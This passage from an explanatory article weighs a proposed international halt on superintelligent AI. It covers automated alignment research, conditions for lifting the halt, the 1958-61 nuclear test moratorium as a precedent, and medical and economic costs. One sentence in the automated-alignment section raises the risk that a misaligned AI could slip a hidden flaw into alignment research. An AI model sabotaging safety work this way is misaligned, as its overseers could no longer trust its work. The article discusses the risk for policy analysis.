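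*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team, falls between Amodei's position and MIRI's. Team member Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The United States and China would verify each other's restraint while several companies continued to scale up slowly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in this scenario roughly doubles every year until superintelligence arrives in 2040. So researchers would have increasingly capable AI to help them, which they would not have during MIRI's halt.

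How much time that help saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of research at human speed. If AI made all of it ten times as fast, it would take three years. If six of the 30 years were work that AI could not speed up, such as watching how systems behave over long periods, the total would be 8.4 years.

OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to automate alignment research and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has made the same goal a key focus. Scher and colleagues think this approach might work if companies were much more cautious, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers must also either align the systems that do the work or get honest work out of misaligned ones. A misaligned system could propose a method with a hidden flaw, and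 people who couldn't have found the solution themselves might miss the flaw. Optimists can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and that researchers can compare the work of several systems.

The draft treaty would still allow some automated alignment research, because researchers could use existing models. The disagreement is over whether to train stronger models for this purpose. If existing models are good enough, a halt could be fairly short.

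### Conditions for resuming

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of successfully solving problems;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning ASI work;
- strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious, globally monitored project exists to carry out the development.

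The first condition is hard to meet during a halt. Researchers could build a record with existing models, but a method that works on those may fail on a much stronger system, which nobody would be allowed to train. The joint project could get around this by training slightly stronger models under supervision and stopping if the methods failed. Barnett and Scher compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. They also expect the range of permitted AI work to grow gradually, so the halt might not end on a single day. But the project would own the world's most dangerous models, and a member could try to steal them.

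Expert agreement is also hard to define. Researchers who expect to work for AI companies have a financial interest in resuming development, while a small group of sceptics could block resumption indefinitely if the rules required near-unanimity. Under the draft treaty, amendments require consensus in the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could prevent the halt from being lifted. Either could also end the halt in practice by leaving the treaty.

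### How a halt could end early

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over a long halt. A halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. To have an 80% chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.7%.

The draft lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms treaties. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country withdrew to race for superintelligence, others would follow. Barnett and Scher say a halt must withstand changes of government better than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after three years and one change of president. A 30-year halt would probably have to outlast at least four American presidents.

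The halt could also weaken without any country leaving it. If it worked, no new disasters would remind people why it existed, and after 20 years many officials would know the incidents of 2026 only from reports. The consensus rule would prevent either power from relaxing the limits alone, and the Council would hold a review conference every three years. But governments could still cut the inspectors' budget or stop investigating small violations.

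Technical progress could make the rules inadequate even if everybody obeyed them. A commenter under *Deconfusing Pauses: Long Term Moratorium vs Slowing AI* argued that as the rest of science advanced, advanced AI would become easier to build and the restrictions would have to become stricter. Barnett and Scher point out that progress by rule-breakers might slow, because new ideas get harder to find and a small illegal group would have few resources. Under the draft, its technical body would test new models to determine when the limits need to change.

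### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons before agreeing how to check each other. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of radioactive fallout created pressure to stop. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same.

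All three countries hurried to test more weapons before talks began on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet tests were continuing. The three countries then stopped testing for almost three years.

The commitment was weak. Time reported that in 1959 the United States and Britain extended it only to the end of the year, while the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until somebody else did. That December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any tests in advance. The talks had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to visit sites where a tremor might have been a test, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,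 saw them as spies. Burr and Montford add that new American data wrongly suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about detection.

Both sides also kept preparing to test. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, the US defence secretary said he had ordered preparations for tests from February 1960. American laboratories continued to develop weapons. In US government records in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an official named Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had worked hard on new designs since 1958 and had probably started organising its next tests in the spring of 1961. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. The United States resumed underground testing that month and atmospheric testing the next spring.

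The Arms Control Association gives these numbers of tests:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

From 1959 to 1962, the three powers averaged about 62 nuclear tests a year, slightly more than the 55 they carried out in 1957. Measured against 1957, they made up for every test they skipped. The average was only about half the 1958 total, but a rush to test before the halt began had inflated that total. An AI halt with a start date announced in advance could cause a similar rush to finish large training runs.

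In March 1962, President Kennedy promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). He said a free society couldn't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. A country that can order scientists to wait would therefore have an advantage when a moratorium ended. Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests, according to Time's *The Atom: Decision to Test*.

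The draft AI treaty goes much further than the moratorium, because it includes inspections and bans the research that would prepare a country to resume. But it also has to work for much longer, and it leaves the chips running, so a country that had kept its code and staff ready could restart large training runs almost at once.

The moratorium spared people some fallout for three years, and the negotiations eventually led to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty lasted, but it allowed underground tests, which both superpowers used to keep improving their weapons. A treaty that banned only the AI activities that are easiest to detect might also last while letting dangerous work continue.

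### A suspected secret project

Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project building ASI despite the treaty against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building ASI themselves. The choice would be hardest if inspections had failed to settle whether such a project existed and the suspected country was too powerful to attack.

In the two-state game described earlier, a state that puts the risk of extinction at 30% should keep to the halt only while it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below about 32%. If it puts the risk of extinction at 50%, it should tolerate a chance of up to 67%. So the same intelligence report could lead one leader to end the halt and another to keep to it, if they estimate the risk of extinction differently.

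For a leader who mainly wants to avoid extinction, abandoning the halt rarely makes sense. Suppose a rival's secret project has a 20% chance of succeeding, and any ASI built in a hurry has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Keeping the halt then carries a 10% risk of extinction, while starting a race that is nearly certain to produce ASI carries a risk of about 50%. Even for a leader who thinks the rival's rule would be as bad as extinction, keeping the halt carries only a 20% chance of disaster. Racing would be better for that leader only if they were almost sure to win and could get the risk from their own ASI below 20%.

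The suspicion could also be wrong. A government that secretly prepared to race, just in case, would give its rival good evidence of cheating, and the rival might then cheat too. Governments could reduce the temptation to prepare secretly by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify leaving and what extra inspections they must try first. The joint project might also help if it gave them an alternative to starting national projects.

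### Stored-up chips and ideas

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. One common objection is that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so progress would jump when it ended. Developers might then go straight to a very powerful system without first learning from the failures of weaker ones.

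Suppose a halt lasts five years and the compute that a given sum buys keeps growing 1.3-fold a year. If a research ban held algorithmic progress to the same rate, a developer with its old budget could resume with a training run that had 14 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as before. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would have about 900 times as much. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that limits training but not research.

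Governments could also raise the training limit gradually. Doubling it every six months would spread a 14-fold jump over about two years and a 900-fold jump over about five. This works only if governments end the halt deliberately and keep inspecting the chips. If the halt collapsed because one country left, rivals would have a strong incentive to use everything they had stored up immediately.

### Monitoring powers and authoritarian rule

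A halt would give governments lists of chips and researchers, and the power to approve or forbid training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is far riskier because ASI might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research.

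Barnett and Scher's comparison may be too favourable to a halt. They also worked on the draft treaty, and they rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium both under a halt and in a world much like today's. However, they doubt that today's light regulation can last, because they expect governments to take more control as AI becomes militarily important.

A longer halt is also more dangerous, because algorithms could improve until inspectors have to check home computers as well as large clusters. National parliaments could require a regular vote to renew the most intrusive powers, even though the treaty itself has no end date.

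### Medical and economic benefits

Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits from AI as one drawback of a halt. In the earlier example, AI cures would prevent 30 million deaths a year, so about 0.4% of humanity would die for each year without them. That assumes a halt would prevent all the cures, but the draft treaty would keep existing models in use and allow new medical ones. The table shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to prevent more deaths than it caused by delaying cures, if we count only people alive today.

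| Length of halt | No AI cures | Half of the cures still arrive | 80% still arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 years | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 40 years | 15 points | 7.5 points | 3 points |

Nobody knows what share of the cures would still arrive. The first column may be closest to the truth if the hardest diseases need general systems much more capable than today's. The last column may be closest if doctors and researchers mainly need time to test treatments and make better use of the tools they have. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born should accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all future lives.

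The economic loss from a halt could be enormous if general AI would otherwise make the economy double every year, as in Plan A. Existing models would still raise productivity as more businesses learned to use them, but probably by far less. A halt would also postpone disruption. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and a halt would give governments more time to decide how everyone else would get an income.
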